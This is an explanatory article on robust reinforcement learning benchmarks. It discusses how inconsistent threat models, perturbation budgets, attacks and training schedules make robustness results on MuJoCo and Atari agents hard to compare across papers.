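# Inconsistent threat models and perturbation budgets in robust reinforcement learning benchmarks

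## How the robustness of a reinforcement learning agent is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. These agents play video games and control simulated robots, but many are brittle. An error in the agent's observations that a person would not notice can make a walking robot fall or cause the agent to lose a game it had been winning. Robust reinforcement learning studies this weakness and tries to reduce it. Its main evidence is a table comparing the reward an agent earns undisturbed with the reward it earns when an adversary tampers with its observations, actions or environment.

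The numbers in these tables depend on many experimental decisions that research groups do not all make the same way, although the tables look much alike from paper to paper.

### Agent, policy and return

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step, the environment is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), and the agent receives the reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

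A convenient example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. Its state is a list of 11 numbers (height, angles and velocities), its action is the torques at three joints, and most of its reward comes from moving forward and staying upright. An episode lasts from the starting position until the robot falls or the time limit expires.

The agent's policy, π, maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. For Hopper, the policy is typically a small neural network that takes the 11 numbers as input and outputs the torques. A common way to train it is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves the policy in many small, limited updates. "Vanilla" PPO means PPO with no defense added.

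The return is the total reward. In theoretical work it is a discounted sum, which Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write as

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where E is the average over many runs and t counts the time steps. Result tables normally give the plain sum over an episode instead. The difference is large: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100 in the formula, while a thousand such steps add up to 1,000 in a table. The return without any perturbation is the clean return; papers also call it natural or nominal reward.

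### The two usual test beds

Hopper is one of a family of control tasks with continuous states and actions that run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The other tasks that appear repeatedly are Walker2d and HalfCheetah (17 numbers per state), Ant (111) and Humanoid (376).

The second test bed is a set of Atari video games such as Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. The agent receives the screen as pixels and chooses from at most 18 joystick moves. The standard agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each move and picks the one with the highest estimate. Returns have no common scale across tasks. A Pong score runs from −21 to 21, while a good RoadRunner score is in the tens of thousands.

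### An adversary between the environment and the agent

Most attacks in this literature change only what the agent observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave this setting its standard form, the state-adversarial MDP. It adds one element to the ordinary MDP, a perturbation set B(s), which contains the false observations an adversary may substitute for the state s.

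1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary picks an observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The agent, which sees only ν(s), chooses its action from π(a|ν(s)).
4. The environment moves on from s, not from ν(s), and pays the reward that belongs to s.

One example from the literature is a car that plans its route from GPS readings. An adversary that falsifies the readings, called a state adversary, does not move the car directly but can cause it to steer into a wall. Other work lets the adversary alter the agent's actions, or tests the agent under changed physics, such as a heavier body or a more slippery floor.

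Without a limit on B(s), the problem is trivial, because an adversary that can show the agent anything can usually make it fail. The limit is usually a number ε, called the perturbation budget. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, B(s) contains every observation in which each number is within ε of its true value, a set called an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The budget is one part of the threat model, which specifies what an adversary may perturb, by how much, how often and with what knowledge of the agent.

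For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the strongest permitted adversary satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ].

The false observation ŝ appears only in the policy, and everything else in the equation depends on the true state. The equation has the same form as the one for an ordinary MDP, except that the adversary minimizes where an agent would maximize. Finding the strongest adversary is therefore itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary's action is its choice of ŝ and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

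A toy task in the same paper shows how far clean and worst-case performance can diverge. The task has three states and two actions, and the best ordinary policy collects a reward of 1 at every step, which gives a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states in place of the true one. If it shows the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first when the agent is in the second or third, every action the policy takes is wrong and its value drops to 0. A policy that tosses a coin in every state is worth 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores its observations. A policy that always takes the first action is worth 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third, so it does better than the coin toss from two states and worse from the other. Under this attack, no policy that looks only at the current observation is best from every state.

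### Why studies attack agents instead of proving them safe

A user would want to know the worst-case return, the lowest return that any adversary within the threat model could cause, but it is rarely available. Zhang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the loss in return: a constant times the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities. In the corrected version by Andam and colleagues, the constant equals 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest one-step reward, or 20,000 times that reward at γ = 0.99. Two discounted returns at this γ can never differ by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the limit is uninformative unless the action probabilities shift by less than about one percentage point. It is much more useful as a reason to train smooth policies than as a guarantee.

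Direct verification works in very simple cases. For one defended Pong agent, the 2020 study certified that no perturbation within the budget could change any action in the test episodes. If some actions are not certified, a verifier has to follow every possible branch of the game, and the number of branches grows exponentially.

Studies report the attacked return, which is the return under the attacks actually run. Apart from sampling error, it can only overestimate the worst-case return, because a better attack may exist.

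### The attacks

The simplest attack is random noise within the budget. A more sophisticated attack uses the gradient of the agent's own network to find the direction in which changing each input number does the most damage. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes this gradient once and shifts every input number by exactly ε in the harmful direction. FGSM came from image classification. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues credit Huang and colleagues with first using it against reinforcement learning agents in 2017.

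A single gradient step is fast but crude. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and keeping the result inside the perturbation set. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a similar iterative method and reports that it works better than a single step. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ten PGD steps with a budget of 1/255, or one brightness level on a 0–255 scale, lowered an undefended DQN's Pong score from a perfect 21 to −21.

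Both methods treat each time step in isolation. Sun and colleagues call such attacks myopic, since the most damaging plan may be to nudge the agent for a while toward a trap. Three attackers that recur in later tables need training of their own before they can do anything:

- **Robust Sarsa (RS)** first learns how much future reward each action brings the fixed agent, then uses gradients to find the observation that triggers a low-value action.
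- **SA-RL** trains a second neural network by reinforcement learning to produce the perturbations, with the agent's losses as its reward and no need to see inside the agent.
- **PA-AD** splits the work between a trained "director", which decides which way to push the agent's action, and an "actor", which computes the perturbation that pushes it there.

RS comes from the 2020 study. It optimizes one step at a time, but the value function it uses takes future reward into account. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the "optimal" attack, which was later named SA-RL. Sun and colleagues introduced PA-AD.

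### The defenses

The same few training methods appear in almost every table. Andam and colleagues divide them into methods that add a penalty to the training objective and methods that train the agent on episodes in which it is attacked. Of the methods below, only ATLA trains on attacked episodes.

- **SA-PPO and SA-DQN**, from the 2020 study, penalize the policy for changing its action when the observation moves within B(s).
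- **ATLA**, from the 2021 study, trains the agent and an SA-RL attacker in alternation. PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD attacker.
- **RADIAL**, which Oikarinen and colleagues proposed in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), trains on losses built from guaranteed bounds on the network's output under perturbation.
- **WocaR-RL**, by Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, estimates the policy's worst-case value without training an attacker, and steers the policy toward actions for which that value is high.

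These methods can be combined. The strongest ATLA agents in the 2021 study also use an SA-PPO-style penalty, so a row's name does not always identify a single technique.

### Reading one row

Zhang and colleagues trained a vanilla PPO agent on Hopper for two million simulation steps and tested it with five attacks at ε = 0.075. The percentages below are calculated from their figures.

| Condition | Mean return ± standard deviation | Share of clean return |
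|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3167.6 ± 541.6 | 100% |
| Random noise | 2915.2 ± 677.7 | 92% |
| Critic attack | 1799.0 ± 935.2 | 57% |
| MAD | 1505.2 ± 382.0 | 48% |
| Robust Sarsa (RS) | 779.4 ± 33.2 | 25% |
| RS + MAD | 733.8 ± 44.6 | 23% |
| Best attack | 733 | 23% |

The budget applies to rescaled observations. If the rescaling divides each reading by its standard deviation, as is usual, the adversary may shift each of Hopper's 11 readings by up to 7.5% of a standard deviation. Well-chosen shifts of that size cut the agent's return by more than three quarters, while random ones barely affect it.

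Two of the attacks are new here. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the observation that changes the agent's action the most, whether or not the change does harm. The critic attack uses the value estimates the agent learned during training. PPO estimates only the value of each state, not of each action in it, so against PPO this attack searches for observations with low estimated value, which don't necessarily lead to bad actions. A good score against the critic attack is therefore weak evidence that a PPO agent is robust.

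"Best attack" means best for the attacker, so the figure is the lowest of the five mean returns, here with the decimals cut off. Later papers tend to quote this figure, but other attacks can lower the return further. At the same budget, SA-RL reduced the return of a vanilla PPO Hopper agent with practically the same clean return to 636 in the 2021 study, and Sun and colleagues reached 160 with PA-AD.

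The ± figures give the spread over 50 episodes of one trained agent. They do not include the variation between training runs with different random seeds, which can be large.

The share of return an agent keeps under attack also has to be read alongside its clean return. In the same table, a PPO agent trained under the critic attack at every step keeps 59% of its clean return under the best attack, compared with 23% for the vanilla agent, but its clean return is only 6.1 because it never learned to hop.

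Even the budget listed for this row is somewhat uncertain. An appendix to the paper reprints the Robust Sarsa result, 779.4 ± 33.2, and describes it as the same result, but gives the budget as 0.05.

A row from another study can stand beside this one only if the two agree on the choices behind them:

- the size of the budget
- the units of the budget, and the data used to rescale the observations
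- the norm, which sets the shape of the perturbation set
- whether the adversary alters observations, actions or the environment's dynamics
- the time steps at which it may act
- its knowledge of the agent
- the version of the environment
- the training algorithm, its settings and the length of training
- the attacks, with their optimization steps and hyperparameter settings
- the rule for picking one trained agent out of several
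- the number of test episodes and the statistic that summarizes them

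## When two robustness figures can be compared

If one paper reports a return of 2,500 for its Hopper agent under attack and another reports 1,500 for a different agent, the first agent is not necessarily more robust. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, warn that such claims are hard to compare because studies differ so much in attack settings, budgets, metrics and reporting. Readers can allow for the differences that push the figures in a known direction, but some have no known direction, and one problem remains even when two papers use identical settings.

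### Worst-case return under a threat model

Write T for a threat model, and treat it as the set of adversaries ν that it allows. The worst-case return of a policy π is then

J*(π; T) = min over ν in T of J(π, ν),

where J(π, ν) is the average return of π while ν interferes. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, use this minimum to measure how far a policy falls short of the best one available.

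If T grows into a larger threat model T′, every adversary in T is still available, so the minimum cannot rise:

if T ⊆ T′, then J*(π; T′) ≤ J*(π; T).

Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.075 with everything else fixed enlarges T. So does letting the adversary act at every step instead of every fourth step, provided it may also leave an observation unchanged. If two papers differ only in one of these ways, a reader can tell which paper's test is harder, but not how much harder.

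Often neither threat model contains the other, and then there is no general ranking of the two. For example, one agent might steer by one of ten redundant sensors and another by the average of all ten. An adversary that may shift any single sensor by 1 unit can move the first agent's estimate by 1 but the second's by only 0.1. An adversary that may shift all ten sensors by 0.2 can move both estimates by 0.2. The single-sensor adversary is therefore more dangerous to the first agent but less dangerous to the second.

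Limits on what the adversary knows about the agent fit this scheme badly. An adversary that cannot see the agent's network might still find the most damaging strategy by chance, so the minimum does not change. However, such limits change what an attack is likely to achieve, and therefore the reported figure.

### What an attack can establish

Write U for the attacked return that a study reports, usually the lowest average among its attacks. Sampling error aside, U is an upper bound on J*, so the gap g = U − J* is never negative. Result tables cannot list this gap because J* is unknown. For two agents under the same threat model,

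J*(π₁) − J*(π₂) = (U₁ − U₂) − (g₁ − g₂).

The agent with the higher attacked return also has the higher worst-case return only if the gap between its two returns does not exceed the other agent's gap by enough to cancel its lead. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) raises the same problem for image classifiers. A high score can come from a strong defense or a weak attack, and the standard evaluation cannot distinguish the two.

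The gaps can be very unequal. Liu and colleagues tested ATLA-PPO and PA-ATLA-PPO, two defenses that train on attacked episodes, with the same budgets and attacks.

| Task | ATLA under SA-RL | PA-ATLA under SA-RL | ATLA under PA-AD | PA-ATLA under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1772 | 1529 | 1232 | 2521 |
| Walker2d | 3663 | 3450 | 1224 | 2248 |
| HalfCheetah | 5058 | 4872 | 2576 | 3840 |
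| Ant | 3765 | 3694 | 220 | 2986 |

ATLA scores higher than PA-ATLA on all four tasks under SA-RL and lower on all four under PA-AD, so each agent does better against the kind of attacker it trained with. ATLA's leads under SA-RL are between 71 and 243 points, less than the spread between episodes, but a study that ran only SA-RL would have ranked ATLA first on every task. On Ant, the PA-AD results show that SA-RL overestimated ATLA's worst-case return by at least 3,545 points and PA-ATLA's by at least 708, and both errors are larger than any of ATLA's leads.

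### What a valid comparison needs

Now let the figures come from two papers, one that tested agent 1 under T₁ and one that tested agent 2 under T₂. Three conditions together justify the statement that agent 1 is more robust:

- Both papers use the same task and measure return on the same scale.
- T₁ contains T₂, so agent 1 faced the harder test.
- There is a lower bound L₁ on agent 1's worst-case return, and it exceeds agent 2's attacked return U₂.

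The conclusion then follows in one line:

J*(π₁; T₂) ≥ J*(π₁; T₁) ≥ L₁ > U₂ ≥ J*(π₂; T₂).

The same reasoning applies to every threat model between T₂ and T₁. If a proof guaranteed agent 1 a return of at least 2,000 at ε = 0.1, and an attack cut agent 2's return to 1,500 at ε = 0.05, agent 1 would be more robust at every budget from 0.05 to 0.1.

An attack cannot establish L₁. If the 2,000 were agent 1's return under an attack, a better attack might reduce it to 500, and the argument would fail. Subtracting the theoretical limit on lost return from the clean return gives a lower bound, but at γ = 0.99 that bound is usually too low to be useful.

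Tasks with a known minimum score, such as Pong, are a small exception. If an attack drives one Pong agent to the minimum of −21, every other Pong agent is at least as robust under the same threat model, regardless of which attacks were used to test it.

If a study searches equally hard for weaknesses in two agents, the gaps g₁ and g₂ may well be similar, and the attacked returns are then reasonable evidence about the order, though not proof. Two separate papers seldom give grounds for assuming that the gaps are similar.

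### Two curves that cross

Even if we knew J* exactly, we could not always rank agents in a single order. Suppose a hypothetical Hopper agent A has a clean return of 3,500 and its worst-case return falls by 300 points for every 0.01 increase in ε. Agent B has a clean return of 2,600 and loses 120 points for the same increase.

| ε | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3500 | 2600 | A by 900 |
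| 0.025 | 2750 | 2300 | A by 450 |
| 0.05 | 2000 | 2000 | tie |
| 0.075 | 1250 | 1700 | B by 450 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 1400 | B by 900 |

Both curves must fall as ε grows, but not necessarily at the same rate. One paper testing at 0.025 and another at 0.075 would correctly rank the two methods in opposite orders, with A ahead at the smaller budget. A reader who compares A's 2,750 from the first paper with B's 1,700 from the second would conclude that A is far ahead, even though B is ahead at 0.075. The ranking also depends on the statistic, since B leads at every budget above zero when the results are measured as a share of clean return.

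Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, proved that for any two sets of perturbation budgets with no member in common, they can construct a dataset and two classifiers such that one makes fewer errors at every budget in the first set and the other makes fewer at every budget in the second. They also found such reversals among published models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images, a model with ordinary adversarial training had the lowest error of four defended models at ε = 1/255 (38%) but the highest at 8/255 (92%, compared with 73% for the best model). Both budgets are within the range that papers on this dataset normally use.

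There is similar evidence for reinforcement learning. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, took a trained HalfCheetah agent and trained it further against attacks of one constant size, then repeated this for several sizes. Each resulting agent was robust to attacks near the size it had trained on, but this robustness carried over poorly to much smaller or larger attacks. Which of these agents appears most robust therefore depends largely on the perturbation budget used in the test.

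The same experiment shows that curves do not have to cross. Schott and colleagues trained another agent against attacks whose size adapts to how much return is still achievable in each state. It had a higher return than the agents trained on uniformly random attack sizes, both on clean inputs and at every attack size tested. The size of the lead is uncertain because they chose the agent's main setting after seeing that setting do best across this range, and used only three training runs per setting.

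### Rankings inside a single paper

The main objection is that readers do not need to compare figures across papers, because many papers run their baselines, the older methods they compete with, through their own tests. The methods then face the same task, budget and attacks, so their ranking is sound even if the absolute numbers do not transfer to other papers.

Shared tests remove much of the trouble, but the order of methods still depends on the attack in the ATLA comparison above, which comes from a single paper. Andam and colleagues searched much harder for attacks, training 2,328 attackers for each method and task, and found similar reversals. One of their new methods, RaC-Radial, is a variant of RADIAL that adjusts the weight of the robustness penalty during training. On HalfCheetah, it ranks second of eight methods under Robust Sarsa and seventh under SA-RL. It ranks seventh on HalfCheetah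 and first on Hopper and Walker2d when methods are compared by their lowest return across all attacks.

The ranking can also depend on the norm. Risse and colleagues compared two classifiers at a common ℓ∞ budget and at a common ℓ2 budget, which limits the overall length of the perturbation, and a different classifier ranked higher under each norm. A table with one budget, one norm and three or four tasks therefore supports a ranking only for those conditions.

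Tuning is harder for readers to check. Researchers usually know their own method best and have less reason to keep adjusting a competitor's settings. A poorly tuned baseline looks fragile even if the attacks are identical. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by using trained agents that the baselines' developers had provided, and Andam and colleagues did so by searching over settings for every method. The choice of approach still matters a great deal. At the same Hopper budget, WocaR-RL's lowest return is 2,390 in Liu and colleagues' table and 596 in Andam and colleagues' table, so RaC-Radial's 1,487 beats the second figure but would lose to the first.

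I therefore think a ranking within a single table is good evidence of how its agents compare under the conditions tested, but weaker evidence of how the methods that produced them compare.

### How far rankings persist

Crossing curves are possible but not necessarily common, and Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that a lead can last. Their method, PROTECTED, keeps a set of policies and shifts between them according to the rewards it collects. They compared it with PA-ATLA-PPO and WocaR-PPO on four MuJoCo tasks at increasing values of ε. At small budgets, PROTECTED was slightly ahead on most tasks and clearly ahead on Walker2d. As ε grew, its return fell more slowly than the baselines' returns. At large budgets, it still led on every task except Hopper, where all three methods had nearly identical returns.

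This test is limited to random noise. At the standard Hopper budget, WocaR-PPO's return is 3,616 without perturbation, 3,633 under noise and 2,390 under SA-RL. The test is reasonable for studying attacks milder than the worst case, which was Liu and colleagues' explicit aim. But they also take the large-budget results as a sign that PROTECTED gives up little worst-case robustness. That inference is weak, because returns under noise are very loose upper bounds on worst-case returns.

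The most detailed recent evidence comes from image classification. Scionis and colleagues measured the accuracy of 30 models over a wide range of budgets and compared the resulting rankings with those at the single budget used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the budget changed. Under ℓ∞, all ten models for the larger ImageNet dataset moved by at least two. But only one pair of models had ℓ∞ accuracy curves that crossed at a budget larger than the leaderboard's, so most of the reordering under that norm seems to happen at smaller budgets. It is unclear how well this carries over to reinforcement learning, because an agent's errors, unlike a classifier's, accumulate over an episode.

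In reinforcement learning, the broadest test so far supports the view that groups of methods keep their ranking as disturbances become more severe. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 kinds of disturbance, including changes to observations, actions and physics. They scored every algorithm on a common scale, with 0 and 100 set by reference returns for each task. The robust group had the higher average score at all four severity levels, although its lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest to 5.1 at the most severe.

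Chen and colleagues found that individual rankings were less stable and depended on the task, the type of disturbance and how it was applied. An agent trained on randomly varied physics did best against changed dynamics and delayed actions, while one trained against a learned observation adversary did best against altered observations and actions. The group result is a reason to expect robust training to help on average, but it is of little use for choosing between two robust agents.

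## How large the perturbation budget is

Two papers can use the same task, attack and norm but different perturbation budgets (ε). The usual budgets for the simulated robots have barely changed in six years. For the Atari game Pong, the largest published budget listed below is 250 times the smallest.

### Budgets on the MuJoCo tasks

Most MuJoCo values come from two papers. Zhang and colleagues (2020) set budgets for PPO agents and for agents trained with DDPG, another continuous-control algorithm, whose policy outputs a single action instead of a probability distribution. Zhang and colleagues (2021) added HalfCheetah and gave Ant a new value. The table also includes values from *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) for "smoothed" agents, which add random noise to many copies of each observation and combine the resulting actions. Every value is an ℓ∞ radius. The 2020 paper applies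 its radii to rescaled observations.

| Study | Agents | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | PPO | 0.075 | 0.05 | – | – | Humanoid 0.075 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | DDPG | 0.075 | 0.05 | – | 0.2 | InvertedPendulum 0.3, Reacher 1.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | PPO | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – |
| Sun and colleagues, 2021 | PPO | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – |
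| Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024 | PPO | 0.075 | 0.075 | – | – | – |
| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | PPO | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 (training budget of their ATLA agents) | PPO | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | – | PointMaze 0.075, FetchReach 0.075 |

The differences within a column are small. One Walker2d budget is 1.5 times the usual one, and the Ant budget fell from 0.2 to 0.15 between 2020 and 2021. The undefended Ant agent also changed, from a DDPG agent with a clean return of 1,487 to a PPO agent with 5,687, so the two sets of results would be hard to compare even at the same ε.

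The differences between tasks are much larger. The budget is 0.05 on Walker2d and 1.5, or 30 times as large, on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm. For the DDPG agents, Zhang and colleagues divided each reading by its standard deviation, so the budgets are in standard deviations. If a reading follows a bell curve, about 87% of its values lie within 1.5 standard deviations of the average. The adversary on Reacher could therefore replace most values with the average and leave the agent with little information. On Walker2d, it could do this for only about 4% of values.

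Schott and colleagues' 2026 sweep on HalfCheetah does not fit in the table because it measures the overall (ℓ2) length of the perturbation. They vary the size of the attack and use a main limit of 0.3 in training, which cannot be compared directly with the 0.15 above.

### Budgets on Atari games

Papers on Atari give budgets either as fractions of 255, the number of steps between black and white, or as decimals on a scale from 0 to 1. The next table shows both.

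| Study | Agents and games | ε, pixels from 0 to 1 | ε in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2021 | undefended DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2021 | undefended DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2021 | undefended DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 0.13 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2021 | undefended A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | all DQN agents, four games | 0.0039 | 1 |
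| Sun and colleagues, 2021 | defended agents, largest budget | 0.0118 | 3 |
| Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024 | all DQN agents, three games | 0.01 to 0.05 | 2.6 to 12.8 |

The largest perturbation budget for Pong is 250 times the smallest (0.05 versus 0.0002). The ratio is about 167 for Freeway and 100 for RoadRunner.

Much of this spread probably comes from the experiments' different purposes. At a budget of one brightness level, ordinary PGD already brings an undefended Pong agent to −21, the lowest possible score, so a stronger attack could not do better. Sun and colleagues wanted to compare attacks and used a budget about 20 times smaller. There, their PA-AD attack still reached −21, while the best older gradient attack reached −14 and SA-RL left the agent at 20 out of 21. Studies that compare defenses need larger budgets, because at small ones every defended agent keeps nearly its full score.

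The smallest budgets also imply an unusual adversary, one who can alter numbers inside the agent's software. Atari pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the screen cannot show a change of 0.05 levels. The adversary would have to make that change after the software has converted the pixels to decimals. Of the 13 budgets that Sun and colleagues use against undefended agents, 12 are below one level. Results at these budgets show how fragile the networks are, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who can only change the picture.

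### The same agents at five budgets

Sun, Gao and Weng tested their DQN agents with PGD at five budgets. They rescaled the scores so that an undefended agent earns 1 without an attack and 0 under attack, and averaged them over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. Their method, S-DQN, adds smoothing to an existing agent.

| Agent | No attack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
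| S-DQN on a RADIAL agent | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.830 | 0.788 | 0.735 |
| S-DQN on an undefended agent | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.660 | 0.601 | 0.498 | 0.377 |
| RADIAL | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.770 | 0.337 | 0.206 | 0.210 |
| SA-DQN | 0.949 | 0.825 | 0.302 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.185 |
| WocaR-DQN | 0.865 | 0.617 | 0.218 | 0.204 | 0.208 | 0.216 |

How large the improvement looks depends on the budget. The paper's main result is that S-DQN scores 2.7 times as high as the best earlier robust agent. That figure matches the scores under PA-AD at ε = 0.05, which are 0.669 for S-DQN on a RADIAL agent and 0.248 for RADIAL alone. Under PGD, the ratio between the same two agents is 0.98 at ε = 0.01, so a paper that tested only at that budget would have reported no improvement. The ratio rises to 1.2 at 0.02, 2.5 at 0.03 and 3.8 at 0.04.

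The ranking of the methods also changes with the budget. RADIAL beats S-DQN built on an undefended agent at budgets of 0.01 and 0.02, then loses to it at every larger budget. Each score is based on only five episodes per game, but the gaps before and after the change are large (0.947 against 0.818 at 0.01, and 0.337 against 0.601 at 0.03). The smoothed agents also faced a stronger version of PGD adapted to them, so the test did not favor them.

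Two studies that used different perturbation budgets give opposite impressions of SA-DQN. In the 2020 study, the version with the strongest guarantees did not lose any score under PGD at 1/255 in Pong, Freeway or RoadRunner. In the 2024 study, SA-DQN's average score falls from 0.949 to 0.302 at 0.02, a budget about five times as large. The results do not conflict, but a reader who saw only one would badly misjudge the method.

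The choice of budget matters most when a paper compares two defenses. A defense's lead over an undefended agent is easier to maintain as the budget changes. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked undefended PPO agents and defended SA-PPO agents at several budgets, and SA-PPO's lowest return was above PPO's at every budget.

### How the values became conventions

In their theory, Zhang and colleagues describe the perturbation set as a set of task-specific "neighboring" states, with bounded sensor errors as an example. The observation should remain meaningful, though inaccurate. A budget chosen on this basis would start from the error of a real sensor, but the paper's experiments section lists the budgets without tying any of them to a sensor.

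The results suggest that the authors chose budgets by their effect on agents. InvertedPendulum, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, has a budget of 0.3, compared with 0.05 for Walker2d. Even at 0.3, four of the five attacks left the undefended agent at its perfect score of 1,000, and only Robust Sarsa reduced it, to 92. At 0.05, the attacks might have had no visible effect.

Later papers reused these budgets. Sun and colleagues state that they use the 2021 budgets for every MuJoCo task. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) keeps 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant, although its main agents learn with soft actor-critic (SAC), which is quite different from PPO. Andam and colleagues (2026) say they use the "standard environment-specific perturbation budgets" of earlier work to keep their results comparable.

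The convention has also spread to tasks for which nobody had set a value. The RobustRLlib benchmark trains its ATLA agents at 0.075 on PointMaze, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, and on FetchReach, where a robot arm moves its gripper to a target. Chen and colleagues list the same settings for these two tasks as for Hopper, including the learning rates and the weight of the robustness penalty, so they apparently copied Hopper's whole configuration. This is a reasonable starting point for training, but an error of 0.075 standard deviations need not be equally serious for a hopping robot and a robot arm.

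### Whether to keep the inherited budgets

One reason to keep these values is that the limited comparisons now possible would disappear if every group chose its own ε. Another is that authors who inherit ε cannot pick the value that makes their method look best. The S-DQN results show how much a method's apparent advantage can depend on the budget.

The values also worked well when they were new. The next table gives the lowest return across attacks as a share of clean return, calculated from the results of Sun and colleagues and of Andam and colleagues. The last column gives the largest share kept by any of the eight agents in the 2026 study.

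| Task and budget | Undefended PPO, 2021 | PA-ATLA-PPO, 2021 | Largest share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 5% | 44% | 57% |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 18% | 54% | 93% |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | below zero | 61% | 99% |
| Ant, 0.15 | below zero | 55% | not tested |

In 2021, perturbations within these budgets could ruin an undefended agent's performance, while a defended agent could keep about half its return. Such a test separates good defenses from bad ones, regardless of what ε means physically.

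By 2026, this was no longer true of every task. The agent that keeps 99% of its clean return on HalfCheetah is a RADIAL agent with a fairly low clean return of 4,054. But RaC-SA, which has the highest attacked return on that task, also keeps 96%, falling only from 4,983 to 4,802 despite the study's very large search for attacks. When agents lose so little, their ranking under attack mostly reflects their clean returns, so the same budget can no longer show which of the best HalfCheetah agents would survive a stronger adversary. Hopper at 0.075 is still a hard test.

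A budget such as "ε = 0.075" has no physical meaning on its own. An engineer who knows a robot's sensor error also needs to know how the study rescaled each reading to tell whether a published result covers that error. The budget also doesn't show how difficult a task is, since 0.15 is now a mild test for the best HalfCheetah agents, while 0.075 is a severe one on Hopper.

Testing at several budgets would solve much of this, but it takes a lot of computation. A learned attacker that is strong at one budget may be weak at another, so each budget needs its own search. Andam and colleagues used about 1,382 processor-hours to attack one method on one task at one budget, and about 33,000 for the whole study. Running all the study's searches at five budgets would take roughly 166,000.

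Researchers therefore tend to sweep budgets with attacks that need little compute. Sun, Gao and Weng ran PGD at all five budgets but PA-AD only at 0.05, and Schott and colleagues used a single-step gradient attack for their sweep. As a result, evidence that covers many budgets is usually weaker than evidence that covers one.

The inherited budget is worth keeping as a common reference point, but it should not be the only one tested. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, testing the best current agents at even one larger budget, with the same learned attackers, would be more informative about them than another result at the inherited budget.

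### Training at one budget and testing at another

Most defenses also need a budget during training, and this may differ from the test budget. Even when a paper gives a single number for both, the agent has usually spent only part of its training at that number. An agent that meets the full perturbation from the start may never learn the task, so the 2020 methods increase ε gradually:

| Method | Training without the robustness penalty | ε rising from zero | Full test budget |
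|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | none | 75% | 25% |
| SA-DDPG | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| SA-DQN | 25% | 67% | 8% |

Two results labeled "ATLA, ε = 0.075" can come from agents trained quite differently, because versions of the same method may follow different schedules. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes an implementation of ATLA that trains the agent at a gradually rising ε and its attacker at the full budget throughout. According to the paper, the gradual increase is meant to keep learning stable, and the original ATLA code did not include one.

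The final training budget matters even more. Schott and colleagues found that on HalfCheetah, an agent trained at one constant attack size does best near that size. A test at ε therefore favors methods trained at ε over those trained at another value. If researchers download an agent trained at 0.05 and test it at 0.075 against a new method trained at 0.075, part of the new method's lead may come from this mismatch.

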